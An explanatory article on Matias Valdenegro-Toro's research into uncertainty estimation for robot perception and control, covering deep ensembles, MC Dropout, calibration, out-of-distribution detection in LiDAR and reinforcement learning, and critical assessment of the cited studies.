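# Matias Valdenegro-Toro on uncertainty and reliability in robot perception and autonomous systems

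## Why a robot should know when its perception is unreliable

Matias Valdenegro-Toro is a Chilean computer scientist who works on machine-learning models that can answer "I don't know", as the University of Groningen's staff page *M.A. (Matias) Valdenegro Toro, Dr* puts it. Valdenegro-Toro worked on robot learning at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Bremen from January 2018 to January 2022, then moved to Groningen as an assistant professor, according to *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2023).

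Valdenegro-Toro works on uncertainty quantification, the study of methods for estimating how reliable each of a model's outputs is. Robots need such methods because many now use neural networks to interpret data from cameras and other sensors, and these networks return an answer for any input. A network that has learned only the categories car, cyclist and pedestrian will classify a fallen tree as one of the three, often with a high score. Roboticists have long dealt with uncertainty, particularly in analytical models, where engineers write the equations themselves. In *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI*, Senanayake (2024) explains why the spread of deep networks makes the problem pressing again. Valdenegro-Toro argues that a robot's perception has to come with a measure of how far to trust it, so that the robot can detect unfamiliar conditions and then defer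 to a person or stop.

### Noise and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model can reduce it. The difference affects what a robot should do next. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024), which Valdenegro-Toro co-wrote, illustrates this with two cases. An unfamiliar object in plain view is a reason to ask a human, who may well recognise it. If something blocks the view, a human looking at the same picture will do no better, so it makes sense to take a new one.

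*I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) shows both kinds of uncertainty on a single curve. The training points lie between −π and π on a sine wave, with added random noise that varies in strength along the wave. An ordinary network fits the wave well inside that range, but outside it the predictions go wrong and the output gives no sign of this. A deep ensemble, a group of networks working on the same problem, gives a variance as well as a prediction. Inside the training range, the variance follows the noise, and more training points there would not eliminate it. Outside the range, the variance grows sharply because there are no data to constrain the curve, and adding training points there would reduce it.

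The ensemble can do this because many different networks fit the same data about equally well. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Different weight settings tend to agree where there are data and to drift apart where there are none. The Bayesian approach therefore keeps a probability distribution over weight settings and averages their predictions:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w) dw

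Here x is the input, y is the output, w is one setting of the weights, and p(w) is how plausible that setting is after training. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods sample a few settings and average over them.

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) built a deep ensemble by training several copies of one network from different random starts, each on the whole training set in a shuffled order, and averaging their predictions. They recommend five copies. Random starts and shuffling made the copies varied enough. An older method gives each copy its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and it made the results worse in their experiments.

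MC Dropout gets varied predictions from a single network by using dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at every step. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. They passed the same input through the network many times with different units off, then used the average as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. In one test, they used carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and predicted the value at a point far beyond the training data. The ordinary network predicted a senseless value with confidence. MC Dropout also predicted a senseless value, but the wide spread showed that the prediction was unreliable. A person or another system would still have to find the right value.

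The two kinds of uncertainty can be separated by comparing several predictions for the same input. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) gives the calculation for numerical outputs, where each network predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric uncertainty, the variance of the means, which measures how much the networks disagree, is the epistemic uncertainty, and the sum of the two is the total uncertainty.

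For classification, the usual uncertainty score is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the classes and is high when no class stands out. If two networks both predict 50:50 for two classes, both predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one predicts 90:10 and the other 10:90, the average is again 50:50, with the same entropy of 1 bit. But each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, and the difference of 0.53 bits measures their disagreement.

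### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should turn out right, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it. To measure it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares two numbers in each bin: the accuracy and the mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

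ECE = Σ n(b)/N × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b and N the number overall. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 0.9 confidence, of which 48 are correct, and 40 at 0.6, of which 26 are correct. Accuracy is 0.80 in the upper bin, a gap of 0.10, and 0.65 in the lower bin, a gap of 0.05. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The classifier is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, so comparing only its overall confidence (0.78) with its overall accuracy (0.74) would hide the underconfidence. Each bin's confidence should be the mean of the confidences in it, but the formula in Valdenegro-Toro's 2021 paper omits the division by the bin's size, which would give the upper bin a "confidence" of 54.

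In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that modern networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On a standard image set, a five-layer network's confidence was close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was far more confident than it was accurate. This no longer holds for every design. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer architectures, including vision transformers, were highly accurate and well calibrated. Engineers can also correct poor calibration with temperature scaling, a simple method that rescales a network's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data.

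Even a well-calibrated classifier may not warn about unfamiliar inputs, because calibration is an average over one collection of inputs and may not hold for another. Suppose engineers fix the classifier above so that its predictions with 0.9 confidence are right nine times in ten. If they then show it 100 pictures of objects that belong to none of its classes, every label will be wrong, whatever the confidence.

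*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) briefly mentions an even simpler case. If 60% of all images show cats, a program that always answers "cat, 0.6" is perfectly calibrated, but it can't flag the images it gets wrong because it gives every image the same score.

Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on 80 distortions, 16 types at five strengths each. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low on clean and mildly distorted images but rose steeply as the distortions grew stronger. Although every method got worse, deep ensembles held up best on most measures, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

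An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data the model was trained on, and detecting such inputs needs a separate test. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every confidence would make a well-calibrated classifier poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

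Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier's confidence can be far too high and still help detect unfamiliar inputs. They used the maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives to its top class. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%, but real digits mostly scored higher, so ranking inputs by this score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Across their image tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

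### The 2021 paper

Valdenegro-Toro's paper appeared at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. It centers on a table of 16 applications. Eight involve robots or vehicles: two fruit detectors for robots, two navigation systems, a grasping system, a drone that avoids obstacles, a tree detector for unmanned vehicles and a self-driving car. The others include chest X-ray diagnosis, emotion recognition and pedestrian tracking. Only a breast-cancer detector used an uncertainty method, an ensemble of three networks. Its developers used the ensemble to raise accuracy and did not show physicians where the networks disagreed. The drone and the grasping system output uncalibrated probabilities.

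Valdenegro-Toro groups the failings into three kinds of mistake. Most developers use no uncertainty method. Some use one that captures only aleatoric uncertainty, for instance by adding an output that estimates the noise, but detecting unfamiliar inputs requires epistemic uncertainty. Others, like the breast-cancer team, have a suitable method but do not act on its uncertainty estimates. Valdenegro-Toro argues in the paper that all applications of computer vision "should use only methods producing calibrated epistemic uncertainty".

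Developers had tools for estimating uncertainty. Another table lists nine probabilistic versions of popular vision networks, six of which estimate both kinds of uncertainty. The paper also gives examples of what goes wrong without them. Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that finds and outlines objects, labelled a Japanese pancake as a bowl with 73% confidence and as a pizza with 78%. After a photograph was converted to greyscale, the same network detected "persons" among plates of food, with 77% and 81% confidence. When a network for labelling street scenes was given a railway scene, its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was high only along the borders between regions, so its scores did not show that the whole scene was unfamiliar.

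### Reasons specific to robots

On 18 May 2021, a month after the paper came out, Valdenegro-Toro gave a talk to a machine-learning meetup in Cologne, *Uncertainty Quantification in Computer Vision and Robotics*, on why robots need to estimate uncertainty. The main difference from ordinary computer vision is that a robot has a body, so mislabelling an object can cause it to move wrongly. Robots also operate near people. Experimental vehicles had hit pedestrians in conditions that development and training had not covered (the paper cites the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona). Robots may also come to work in care homes for the elderly, where Valdenegro-Toro wants algorithms tuned for maximum safety. For robots that learn by trial and error, he asks for control policies that take no action when the surroundings differ too much from those in training.

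Refusing to act can also be dangerous. The paper lists a vehicle stopping suddenly after a false detection as one of the hazards of bad perception. A robot that stopped at every doubtful reading would be useless and, on a fast road, unsafe, so the uncertainty score has to be good enough to keep false alarms rare.

The talk uses a scale from *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) that grades robot vision by what it can learn and report. At level 0, a system handles only the classes it was trained on and gives uncalibrated scores. Sünderhauf and colleagues placed the best object detectors of the time there, including Mask R-CNN. Level 1 requires calibrated confidence. Level 2 requires the system to identify objects of unknown classes reliably, without being fooled by unfamiliar data. Levels 3 to 5 concern learning new things during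 use.

Calibration is particularly useful in robots because they seldom depend on one sensor. If a network is right seven times in ten when it reports a confidence of 0.7, the robot can use the ordinary rules of probability to combine its output with other sensor readings and prior knowledge. Guo and colleagues give the example of a car that should rely more on its other sensors when deciding to brake if its camera network cannot tell whether something is in the way. But the scale puts calibration and the recognition of unknowns on different levels, and the results of Ovadia and colleagues support that separation. Valdenegro-Toro asks for both with the phrase "calibrated epistemic uncertainty".

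As recently as 2026, a talk announced by the University of Southern Denmark (SDU, 2026) called for AI used in surgery and remanufacturing to have a built-in ability to quantify uncertainty. The tolerable error in these fields is several orders of magnitude smaller than in most image or text tasks.

### How far the argument holds

The survey is weaker evidence than the paper's term "meta-analysis" suggests. Valdenegro-Toro chose the applications by hand, considering popular methods, public interest and contact with people, and describes no systematic search. Some entries are general-purpose methods, such as OpenPose for body posture, rather than deployed products. The table makes it plausible that neglect of uncertainty was common in 2021, but it cannot show how common.

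The definition of overconfidence is a worse problem. For a task with C classes, the paper's definition means any wrong prediction with a confidence above 1/C can count as overconfident. But the probabilities add up to one, so the top class always has at least 1/C, and exactly 1/C only when all classes tie. With ten classes, a wrong answer at 11% would qualify. The definition therefore covers almost every error a classifier can make, including those of a perfectly calibrated one, which should be wrong four times in ten when its confidence is 0.6. Overconfidence in the calibration sense is a property of groups of predictions. The greyscale "persons" at 81% are alarming under any definition, but the 1/C rule puts them in the same category as errors where the classes were nearly tied.

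The paper also overstates one of its sources. It cites Hendrycks and Gimpel for the claim that class confidences cannot detect misclassified or out-of-distribution examples, but their main finding was that these scores often can, even though they are misleading when read as probabilities. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still treated the method as a baseline that is hard to beat. An ordinary network's scores therefore offer some protection, though weak, and a method that needs more computation should have to outperform them.

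It is less clear now than it was in 2021 that epistemic uncertainty deserves special emphasis. In 2022, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori found that epistemic and aleatoric estimates interact, and that aleatoric estimates become unreliable outside the training range. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the two are highly correlated and that no single estimate is best for every task. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, cites evidence that aleatoric estimates detect out-of-distribution inputs about as well as epistemic ones. If that holds for robots, a developer may lose little by choosing a method that estimates aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty.

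De Jong and colleagues dispute part of this. They argue that a high correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates proves nothing by itself, because hard images are often both noisy and unfamiliar, so sound estimates should rise together. They instead varied the amount of training data from 1% to 100%, which should change only the epistemic estimate, and separately scrambled a growing share of the labels, which should change only the aleatoric one.

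No method passed both tests fully. Deep ensembles with the entropy calculation described above came closest. In the February 2026 version of the paper, such an ensemble was trained from scratch on the large ImageNet collection, and its epistemic estimate behaved as it should, but its aleatoric estimate still shifted with the amount of training data. This is fairly encouraging for Valdenegro-Toro's demand, which depends on the epistemic estimate, though the result comes from photographs and the method requires running several networks. It is less so for a robot that must choose between asking a human and taking a new picture, because that choice requires both estimates.

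The most serious limit, which Valdenegro-Toro concedes in the 2021 paper, is that methods with high-quality epistemic estimates can still fail on some unfamiliar or changed inputs. The Cologne slides include a small example, a list of entropies for images of handwritten digits and clothing that illustrates OOD detection. The values reach 1.58 for digits and 2.15 for clothing, but both sets also include images with an entropy of practically zero. A robot that stopped only above some fixed entropy would not stop for those images, so its builders still need to test even an approved method on the unfamiliar scenes the robot is likely to meet.

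## Recognising unfamiliar scenes and failing sensors

Many outdoor robots rely on a laser scanner (LiDAR), which sends out pulses of light and measures distance from the reflections. Each reflection gives one point in space, and the full set of points is called a point cloud. A neural network then assigns every point a class such as road, car or person, which is called semantic segmentation. The robot can use the labelled cloud to work out where it can drive and roughly where other objects are. If the network confidently labels an unfamiliar obstacle as road, the robot may drive into it.

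Standard image networks need a regular grid of pixels, but the points in a cloud are irregularly spaced. Some networks therefore project the cloud onto a sphere around the scanner and treat the result as an image, while others process the points directly. Valdenegro-Toro has helped test uncertainty methods on both types.

### Uncertainty for every point

The first study, from Valdenegro-Toro's time at DFKI, was *Evaluating Uncertainty Estimation Methods on 3D Semantic Segmentation of Point Clouds* (Bhandary K, Hochgeschwender and colleagues, 2020). It compared deep ensembles, MC Dropout and MC DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units. The study used DarkNet21Seg, a network that projects the point cloud, on street scans with 19 classes. The test set had 4,071 scans of about 100,000 points each.

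They measured label quality by intersection over union. For cars, this is the number of points correctly labelled as car, divided by the number that belong to a car, were labelled as car, or both. If a scan contains 100 car points and the network labels 100 points as car, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.

The unmodified network's average score across the classes was 0.449, compared with 0.485 for an ensemble of ten, 0.470 for the best Dropout version and 0.444 for the best DropConnect version. The ensemble's gains levelled off at eight to ten networks and varied by class. The score for bicycles rose from 0.156 to 0.264, but the score for trucks fell from 0.170 to 0.148. Every method scored 0.000 for motorcyclists.

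The uncertainty estimates were more useful than that last figure suggests. Entropy was high for motorcyclists and other classes that the network labelled badly, and low for roads and cars. It also rose along the borders between objects and where points were sparse. Unlike ensembles, dropout has a rate to set, and it needed careful tuning because the labels were best when the network dropped 10% of its units, while calibration was best at 20%.

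All these results concern classes that the network had learned. Bhandary K and colleagues left unfamiliar inputs to future work.

### Indoor scans and missing colour

Two years later, Veeramacheneni and Valdenegro-Toro (2022) ran that test in *A Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection*. They trained RandLA-Net, which processes points directly, on Semantic3D, a set of coloured outdoor scans with eight classes, including buildings, cars and vegetation. They then gave it unfamiliar data. Benchmark A uses indoor scans from S3DIS, and Benchmark B uses the Semantic3D scans with the colour removed to imitate a sensor fault. For each point, they computed the maximum softmax probability and the entropy, and used AUROC to measure how well each score separated familiar points from unfamiliar ones.

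They compared deep ensembles, Dropout and Flipout. In a Flipout network, each weight is a bell curve instead of a single number. Training sets the centre and width of the curve, and every run of the network draws a new value from it, so predictions vary between runs.

Flipout itself is a way to make such networks easier to train. Networks learn from batches of examples, and a separate draw of all the weights for each example would cost too much. A whole batch therefore usually shares one draw, whose random error affects every example and does not average out. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, solved this with random signs. They draw one set of deviations from the centre values, ΔW, and then change the signs for each example n:

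ΔW(n) = ΔW ∘ r(n) s(n)ᵀ

Here r(n) and s(n) are random lists of +1 and −1, and ∘ means multiplying matching entries. A weight that deviates by +0.3 for one example may deviate by −0.3 for the next. Both values are equally likely because the bell curve is symmetric, so every example still gets a valid draw. A pass through the network takes roughly twice as much computation as one with a shared draw.

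The table gives the AUROC for maximum softmax probability. Entropy gave similar values.

| Networks or passes | A: ensemble | A: Flipout | A: Dropout | B: ensemble | B: Flipout | B: Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.700 | 0.533 | 0.679 | 0.642 | 0.663 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.779 | 0.584 | 0.768 | 0.637 | 0.694 |
| 10 | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.602 | 0.778 | 0.637 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.893 | 0.773 | 0.598 | 0.770 | 0.630 | 0.684 |

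An ensemble of one is an ordinary network, so the first row includes the simple baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. On the indoor scans, the baseline reached only 0.620, and five networks raised this to 0.840. The extra computation mainly improved detection. On familiar scans, the same five networks raised the labels' mean intersection over union only from 68.2% to 69.5%. Flipout did best with a single pass but never reached 0.80, and Dropout stayed near 0.60.

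The missing colour was harder to detect because RandLA-Net relies mainly on shape. Indoor scans have different shapes from outdoor ones, but removing the colour leaves every point where it was, so the network can label a car as confidently as before. Uncertainty rose mostly on walls and low vegetation, which the network tended to confuse with buildings and man-made terrain without colour.

Benchmark B also requires more than uncertainty about labels can provide. If the network correctly labels a car's points without colour data, its confidence is justified, but the AUROC counts those points as missed detections. A simple check of the raw data would reveal an empty colour channel, so uncertainty estimates are more valuable for faults that the engineers did not anticipate.

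### From point scores to a robot's decision

The AUROC of 0.893 applies to single points, so it does not measure how likely a robot is to notice that it has entered a building. Noticing this could be much easier, since the robot could combine the scores of many thousands of points. Spotting one strange object on a familiar street could be harder because the object covers few points, and neither benchmark includes such a case.

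The benchmark also counts every indoor point as unfamiliar, although the network labelled many indoor walls as "building", which is partly right. The network failed more clearly on cabinets and posters, which it labelled as low vegetation.

The indoor scans also differ from the outdoor ones in that the indoor scanner's software first builds a surface out of triangles, then takes points from it. Veeramacheneni and Valdenegro-Toro noticed triangular patterns in the network's predictions, so some of the high AUROC on benchmark A may come from traces of this processing rather than from rooms and furniture. Testing the network on indoor scans made with the outdoor scanner would show how much.

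A robot would also need a threshold for raising an alarm. Veeramacheneni and Valdenegro-Toro picked the best thresholds after seeing the test results. For an ensemble of ten, these were a top probability of 0.755 on benchmark A and 0.790 on benchmark B. A robot can't know beforehand which problem it will meet, so it wouldn't know which threshold to use. If a threshold wrongly flagged 5% of familiar points, a scan of 100,000 familiar points would produce 5,000 false alarms. No robot acted on the scores, so the study didn't test whether stopping or asking for help would make one safer.

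The comparison between methods was also unequal. Every member of the ensemble was a complete, separately trained network. Flipout changed only the last three layers and Dropout acted at a single place near the output, so neither could vary how the network extracted shapes from the points. In the 2020 study, where dropout layers ran through the whole network, Dropout came much closer to the ensemble, though that study measured labelling, not detection. The low Dropout scores may therefore reflect where the dropout was placed more than the method. Twenty full networks also need about twenty times the computation of one, and Valdenegro-Toro has since worked on ensembles that need less computation because they share layers.

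### Separating noise from missing knowledge

The scores in both benchmarks reflect total uncertainty, which rises for ambiguous points as well as unfamiliar ones. A robot that should move closer when a point is ambiguous but ask a person when it is unfamiliar needs separate estimates, and their quality depends on the method and the formula. In 2022, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori tested four methods on photographs of faces whose emotions human annotators disagreed about. Flipout gave zero epistemic uncertainty even for wrong answers, and they advised against using it for this purpose. But de Jong and colleagues, using the entropy calculation, found that Flipout separated the two kinds of uncertainty better on average than deep ensembles did across four small datasets. They also found that when they adapted a network already trained on one image collection to another, a common shortcut, the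 epistemic estimates became very small and the two kinds were almost impossible to tell apart. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses their criterion and splits epistemic uncertainty by class. A robot could then treat doubt between car and truck as less urgent than doubt between road and person.

### Giving the network the sensor's noise level

Engineers often know how noisy a sensor is, but most networks receive only the measurement. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025) built networks that also take the noise level as input, expressed as a standard deviation. A network that uses this information properly should become less confident as the noise increases.

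They first used a toy problem in which the network separates two interlocking crescents of points. They trained at a noise level of 0.2 and tested at levels from 0 to 2. Only deep ensembles and Flipout became clearly less confident as the noise increased. MC Dropout, MC DropConnect and a single-network method called DUQ changed little, and an ordinary network became badly miscalibrated. They found a similar result with small greyscale pictures of clothing, where they left out DUQ to save computation. When the task was to predict a number, ensembles again responded most clearly and Flipout less so.

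The researchers then trained the networks on several noise levels. With five levels in the training data, most methods' confidence hardly changed during testing. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich warn that a network that ignores the noise level may fail to recognise abnormal data.

The design of the experiment suggests a different explanation. According to the paper, the first input was always the original data point, and only the stated noise level changed. The correct answer was therefore just as easy to find at every level, so a network trained on many levels did not need the second input. The ensembles in the first experiment may have lost confidence only because their training data did not include such high noise values, not because they had learned how noise affects a measurement. That could still help a robot detect a failing sensor if the sensor reported its noise correctly. A stronger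 test would also make the measurements noisier and use real sensor data.

### Confidence stated in words

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and a user can ask them how confident they are. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested whether this stated confidence falls when image quality drops. They gave GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus 78 questions about images. They used each image in its original form and with three kinds of damage (random noise, blur and JPEG compression) at five strengths. The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

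The models were overconfident in most of the experiments, and their calibration error grew as the damage to the images got worse. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly answered, with 95% confidence, that there was a tag on its ear. After the researchers added moderate noise to the image, it answered with the same confidence that there was nothing unusual. In a counting task, the models had to give 95% confidence intervals, but most of the time fewer than a quarter of the intervals contained the right number.

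Sometimes a model refused to answer because the image was too damaged, which is close to what Valdenegro-Toro wants from a robot. GPT-4 Vision refused most often on the harder questions and was also the best calibrated. But the scores left out refusals, so a model could improve its calibration score by declining questions it would have got wrong. The image sets were small, and newer models have replaced all three.

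The companies did not give access to the probabilities that these models assigned to their words. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, therefore tested the same idea with two small open models, using 100 photographs of food and six kinds of damage. The stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition. The average probability of the words in its answers was a better guide to whether the answer was right. Under strong glare, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.91 for the word probabilities and 0.69 for the stated confidence. Some other comparisons are very weak, because a model that is right on 99 of 100 photographs provides only one error to detect.

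The clearest result came from very dark images, where Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, close to random guessing among four options. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its word probabilities by 0.06. The second model, SmolVLM, failed in the same way. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, much as a check of the raw data would catch the missing colour in benchmark B.

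### Detecting unfamiliar objects in 3D now

The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) divides current methods into four families. The first uses a network's final outputs, as Veeramacheneni and Valdenegro-Toro did. The second measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. The third trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar data, so that a poor reconstruction signals an unfamiliar input. The fourth generates artificial unfamiliar examples and trains the detector on them.

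The review also distinguishes new kinds of object from changes in how familiar objects look. Benchmark B is an example of a change in appearance, which many detection methods do not target.

Li and colleagues found relatively little research on LiDAR. Most of it applied existing methods to point clouds without considering that the clouds are sparse and that objects hide one another. Researchers also often ignored speed, although one system from 2024 processed 76 scans a second on an ordinary graphics card.

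Test data are another weakness. Researchers often insert artificial objects into real scans. The review cites an objection that these objects may reflect light differently or lack the natural gaps that occur where something blocks the view. A detector could then learn to spot the insertion instead of the unfamiliar object, much as the network on benchmark A may have responded to the different scanner.

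The review states that LiDAR has no dedicated benchmark for this task, but two months earlier *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) had introduced a LiDAR dataset for finding unexpected objects in driving scenes. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) still inserts computer models of objects into scans from three driving datasets, but adjusts their points to match the scanner's pattern.

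*Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (November 2026) calculates uncertainty from the local geometry of the point cloud, independently of the network that labels the points, and examines whether this uncertainty is related to labelling errors. The same estimate can therefore be used with different networks. It would not have helped with benchmark B, where the geometry stayed the same.

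## Detecting when a robot's controller or hardware is failing

A robot can label its surroundings correctly and still fail, because its controller chooses a bad action or a motor does not carry out a good one. An unfamiliar input (a situation unlike those in training), a wrong output (an action that does not achieve the task) and a physical fault can each occur without the others. A robot arm may pick up a cup of a new colour without trouble, yet drop one it has handled many times. An underwater vehicle with a fouled propeller may hold its course because the controller drives the motor harder, so its sensor readings and path look normal. Valdenegro-Toro has worked on uncertainty in learned controllers and on faults in underwater thrusters.

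### Uncertainty in a control policy

A control policy is the rule a robot uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In reinforcement learning, a network learns this rule by trial and error, guided by a reward for good results. One common type, the deep Q-network (DQN), predicts the value of each possible action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it, and picks the action with the highest value. Another type, DDPG, outputs the action itself, which suits actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to turn a joint.

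Deep ensembles and MC Dropout also work here. They give several predictions of a value or an action for the same observation, and the standard deviation of these predictions is the uncertainty. Suppose five networks estimate the value of a push to the left as 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52. The mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 1.4. If the estimates are instead 20, 25, 45, 70 and 90, the mean is still 50 but the standard deviation is 26.6, and a robot could use that as a signal to stop.

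Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this spread reveals that conditions have changed. They used deep ensembles, MC Dropout and MC DropConnect. DropConnect differs from dropout in what it switches off. A layer with inputs x and weights W computes a(Wx), where a is a simple fixed function, and the two methods change this to:

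Dropout: m ∘ a(Wx)

DropConnect: a((M ∘ W)x)

Here m holds a random 0 or 1 for each unit in dropout, and M holds one for each weight in DropConnect. For a layer with 100 inputs and 50 units, m has 50 entries and M has 5,000. With DropConnect, a unit therefore seldom disappears but often loses some of its inputs. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro found it hard to choose a drop rate for either method at which the policies could still learn their tasks.

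### The 2021 benchmark

They trained policies on three standard simulated tasks. In Cartpole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. In Pendulum, it applies a turning force to swing a pole upright. In Pong, it plays the video game from screen images. They then altered each task. For Cartpole, they changed gravity, the pushing force, the pole's length or one of the two masses to between a tenth and ten times its normal value, which gave 90 versions. Pendulum had 40 versions. For Pong, they altered only the images, adding motion blur, pixelation or one of two kinds of noise.

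They ran the trained policies on the altered versions and kept only the versions in which the policy failed. The AUROC then measured how well the spread separated observations in these versions from observations in the original task. This selection focuses the test on changes that matter, but it leaves out every change the policy could handle, so the test does not penalize a detector for raising alarms at harmless changes.

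The paper's main text reports the best of five trials for each method, and an appendix gives the means. The table shows both the best and mean results for some of the altered versions.

| Altered version | Method | Best trial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole 4 times as long | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| Cartpole, pole 4 times as long | DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| Cartpole, gravity 10 times as strong | Ensemble | 0.833 | 0.772 |
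| Cartpole, gravity 8 times as strong | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| Cartpole, gravity 5 times as strong | Dropout | 0.759 | 0.685 |
| Pendulum, pole a tenth as long | Ensemble | 0.619 | 0.602 |
| Pendulum, pole 5 times as long | DropConnect | 0.726 | 0.636 |
| Pendulum, pole 5 times as heavy | Dropout | 0.726 | 0.684 |
| Pong, motion blur | Ensemble | 0.910 | 0.897 |
| Pong, motion blur | DropConnect | 0.707 | 0.695 |

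According to the abstract, ensembles detect unfamiliar conditions best and vary least between trials. On Cartpole, the longer pole is the only version with reported results for both the ensemble and DropConnect, and their means differ by 0.003. The other versions tested differ by method, probably because each method's policy failed under different conditions. On Pendulum, the ensemble was tested on shorter and lighter poles and the other methods on longer and heavier ones, so its low scores do not show whether it is better or worse than they are.

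The evidence for the ensemble is clearest in Pong, where it had the higher mean on eight of the 11 versions used to test both methods (there are no Dropout results). It scored much higher on motion blur, but the two were close on noise. More damage did not always make detection easier, as the ensemble's mean fell from 0.823 to 0.634 when pixelation increased.

The claim about variation is weaker. On Cartpole, Dropout's standard deviations across trials ranged from 0.013 to 0.069, and the ensemble's were 0.045 and 0.064. On pixelated Pong, the ensemble scored exactly 0.823 in all five trials, which Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro take as a sign of reproducibility. Newly trained networks would be unlikely to score the same to three decimals each time, and pixelation, unlike noise, is not random, so the five trials may have reused the same trained networks. If so, the small variation on Pong is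 little evidence of how much scores would vary between newly trained ensembles.

Pendulum was hard for every method. Even in Dropout's best trial, the spread rose above the alarm threshold in the middle of an ordinary episode. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro noted that scores were lower with DDPG than with DQN and called for more experiments. One possible reason is that the task caps the turning force, so networks that all output the maximum will match even in a situation that none of them has learned.

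### When the networks agree and are wrong

A Cartpole policy receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and turning speed of the pole, but not the strength of gravity. If gravity changes, each observation can still look ordinary, and the spread grows only once the change has brought the cart and pole into states that were rare in training.

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general objection to detectors based on value uncertainty. A policy can remain confident about the value of a state even when the world no longer responds to actions as it did in training, so these detectors will miss the change. Their detector instead monitors transitions, the steps from one state to the next. Five networks learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and the detector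 raises an alarm when all five reconstruct it badly.

They also retested the DropConnect detector from 2021, but not the ensemble. Its overall AUROC was between 0.589 and 0.713 on four tasks, compared with 0.759 to 0.875 for the new detector. But when they changed only the physical settings of Cartpole, DropConnect reached 0.750 and the new detector 0.737. The objection therefore holds better for some tasks than for others. Their test was also harder than the one in 2021, because they drew the altered settings at random instead of keeping only those in which the policy failed.

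The guarantee in Prashant and colleagues' title is that their method will detect a chosen share of unfamiliar transitions, say 95%, but they set the threshold using only data from the normal environment. As they describe the procedure, about 95% of normal transitions also have errors above the 95% threshold, so a single network would flag nearly everything. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms and use five networks to reduce them.

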